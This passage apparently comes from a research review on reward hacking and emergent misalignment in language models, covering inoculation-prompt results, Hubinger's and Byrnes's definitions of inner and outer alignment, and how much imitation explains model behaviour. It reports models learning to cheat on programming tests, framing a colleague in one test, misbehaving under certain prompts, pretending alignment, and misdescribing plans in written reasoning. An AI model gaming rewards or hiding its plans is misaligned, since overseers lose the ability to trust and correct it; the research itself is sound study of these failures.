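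Other attempts to reproduce the wider misalignment have had uneven results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models and found that they cheated consistently but were not consistently misaligned. The model with the highest overall rate of misalignment, 14.8%, misbehaved in 71% of runs of one test, in which it could frame a colleague for its own benefit, but in only 3% of runs of another. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha's group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

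Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied programming environments without telling them how to cheat. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. Both still scored close to zero on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except for one test that the original Kimi model also sometimes failed. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation by telling a model partway through training that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and the model's other behaviour barely changed.

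Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of separate tricks rather than a general disposition. Documents about cheating might matter because they train a model to group many separate tricks into a single trait, which it may then associate with a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too weak. Either way, neither a flawed reward nor a change of prompt leads to one particular motive.

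An inoculated model may also be less safe than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under a prompt telling them to be evil. They later misbehaved under some system prompts, including a benign one. The training prompt may therefore have tied part of the bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

### What researchers and laboratories call these failures

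Hubinger's use of the terms has changed. In his November 2025 essay, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, he describes outer alignment as "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are". He describes inner alignment as the problem of making sure that models don't generalize in misaligned ways, so that they behave well for the right reasons even where nobody can check. Neither description mentions mesa-optimizers, which his 2020 definition of inner alignment required. His new description of inner alignment is close to Shah's broad use.

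By these descriptions, Hubinger thought in late 2025 that developers had not yet really encountered the outer problem, because people could still read and judge what models did. They had encountered the inner problem, but only in an easy form, since the written reasoning of misaligned models tended to reveal the misalignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike making a similar point about oversight, that researchers are still working "on easy mode". This holds only while people can follow what the models are doing.

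By Byrnes's definition, which gives a different count for the same events, the developers of Avalon-M1 repaired many outer failures in a single training run. Hubinger considers such faults part of the easy part of alignment, because people can detect them and train them away.

Hubinger's largest worry still involves deceptive alignment, the part of the 2019 paper that sounds most like an inner alignment problem. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, at 20–25%, because this training could select for agents with long-term goals that pretend to be aligned. In 2025 he wrote that developers had done little of this training but were clearly moving towards it.

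Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two sources of misalignment. Developers' technical reports more often use the term "reward hacking", which in *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, means earning high rewards by exploiting the environment or the evaluation.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, which loses the distinction the two terms were meant to draw. Azarbal and colleagues point out that "reward hacking" has two meanings. Some people use it only for exploiting a faulty reward in training, while others use it for any behaviour that seems like something a careless grader would reward, such as taking shortcuts or hiding mistakes. A model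 whose rewards were all correct can become a reward hacker only in the second sense.

### How far imitation explains language models

Byrnes doesn't expect his definitions to fit language models well, because he thinks these models get their abilities mainly from imitation. When the next letter in the training text is "a", pre-training directly makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. He argues that nothing similar happens in people, who copy others only when they want to. If a current language model does something skilful, he says, 99% of the explanation is that people would do it in similar circumstances. For the brain-like systems he has in mind, 99% of the explanation would be that the action is part of a plan the system wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards.

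In *Foom & Doom 2*, he supports the 99% with partly invented numbers for a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pre-training | 0.1% | 156 |
| After feedback from people or AI | 1% | 3.3 |
| After training on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Each bit doubles the chance, and the last column follows from his figures. On those figures, pre-training accounts for about 95% of the total, somewhat less than 99% but still nearly all of it.

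The calculation is a reasonable argument about where a model's abilities come from, but a weaker one about its motives. The last two stages add only about eight bits, yet they raise the chance of success by a factor of 300. Eight bits would also be enough to pick out one of about 300 characters that a pre-trained model could play, so reinforcement learning could determine what a model is trying to do while adding very little to what it can do. Hubinger similarly worries that reinforcement learning could select a misaligned character from those that pre-training made available.

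Byrnes partly allows for this. He thinks training on checkable answers selects for success by any means, and so increases the share of treacherous behaviour. He wrote in 2025 that his rule of thumb might stop being true if developers did enough of this training, in which case people should worry more about deception. In the January 2026 revision of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, he still said that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitation. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) describes post-training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning choosing actions for their results.

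The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of his view. *Countdown-Code* found that a few bad examples before reinforcement learning greatly changed what its models learned during reinforcement learning. The way Jose and Stastny's models generalized from cheating seems to come from associations in ordinary text. In both cases, reinforcement learning built on what the models had learned in earlier stages of training.

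But reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour enough to matter. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every problem, but both of their models found one that did. Højmark and colleagues also measured a growth in reward-seeking in o3. When a model's behaviour changes this much during reinforcement learning, "people would do the same" is an incomplete explanation, and developers need to know which behaviour the reward function rewarded.

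The reward function is a better reference point for language models trained with more reinforcement learning, but methods such as GRPO still provide no value function to compare it with. Researchers have to infer the model's objective from its behaviour, its written reasoning or its internal activity, and the divergence penalty gave one model an incentive to misdescribe its plans in its written reasoning.
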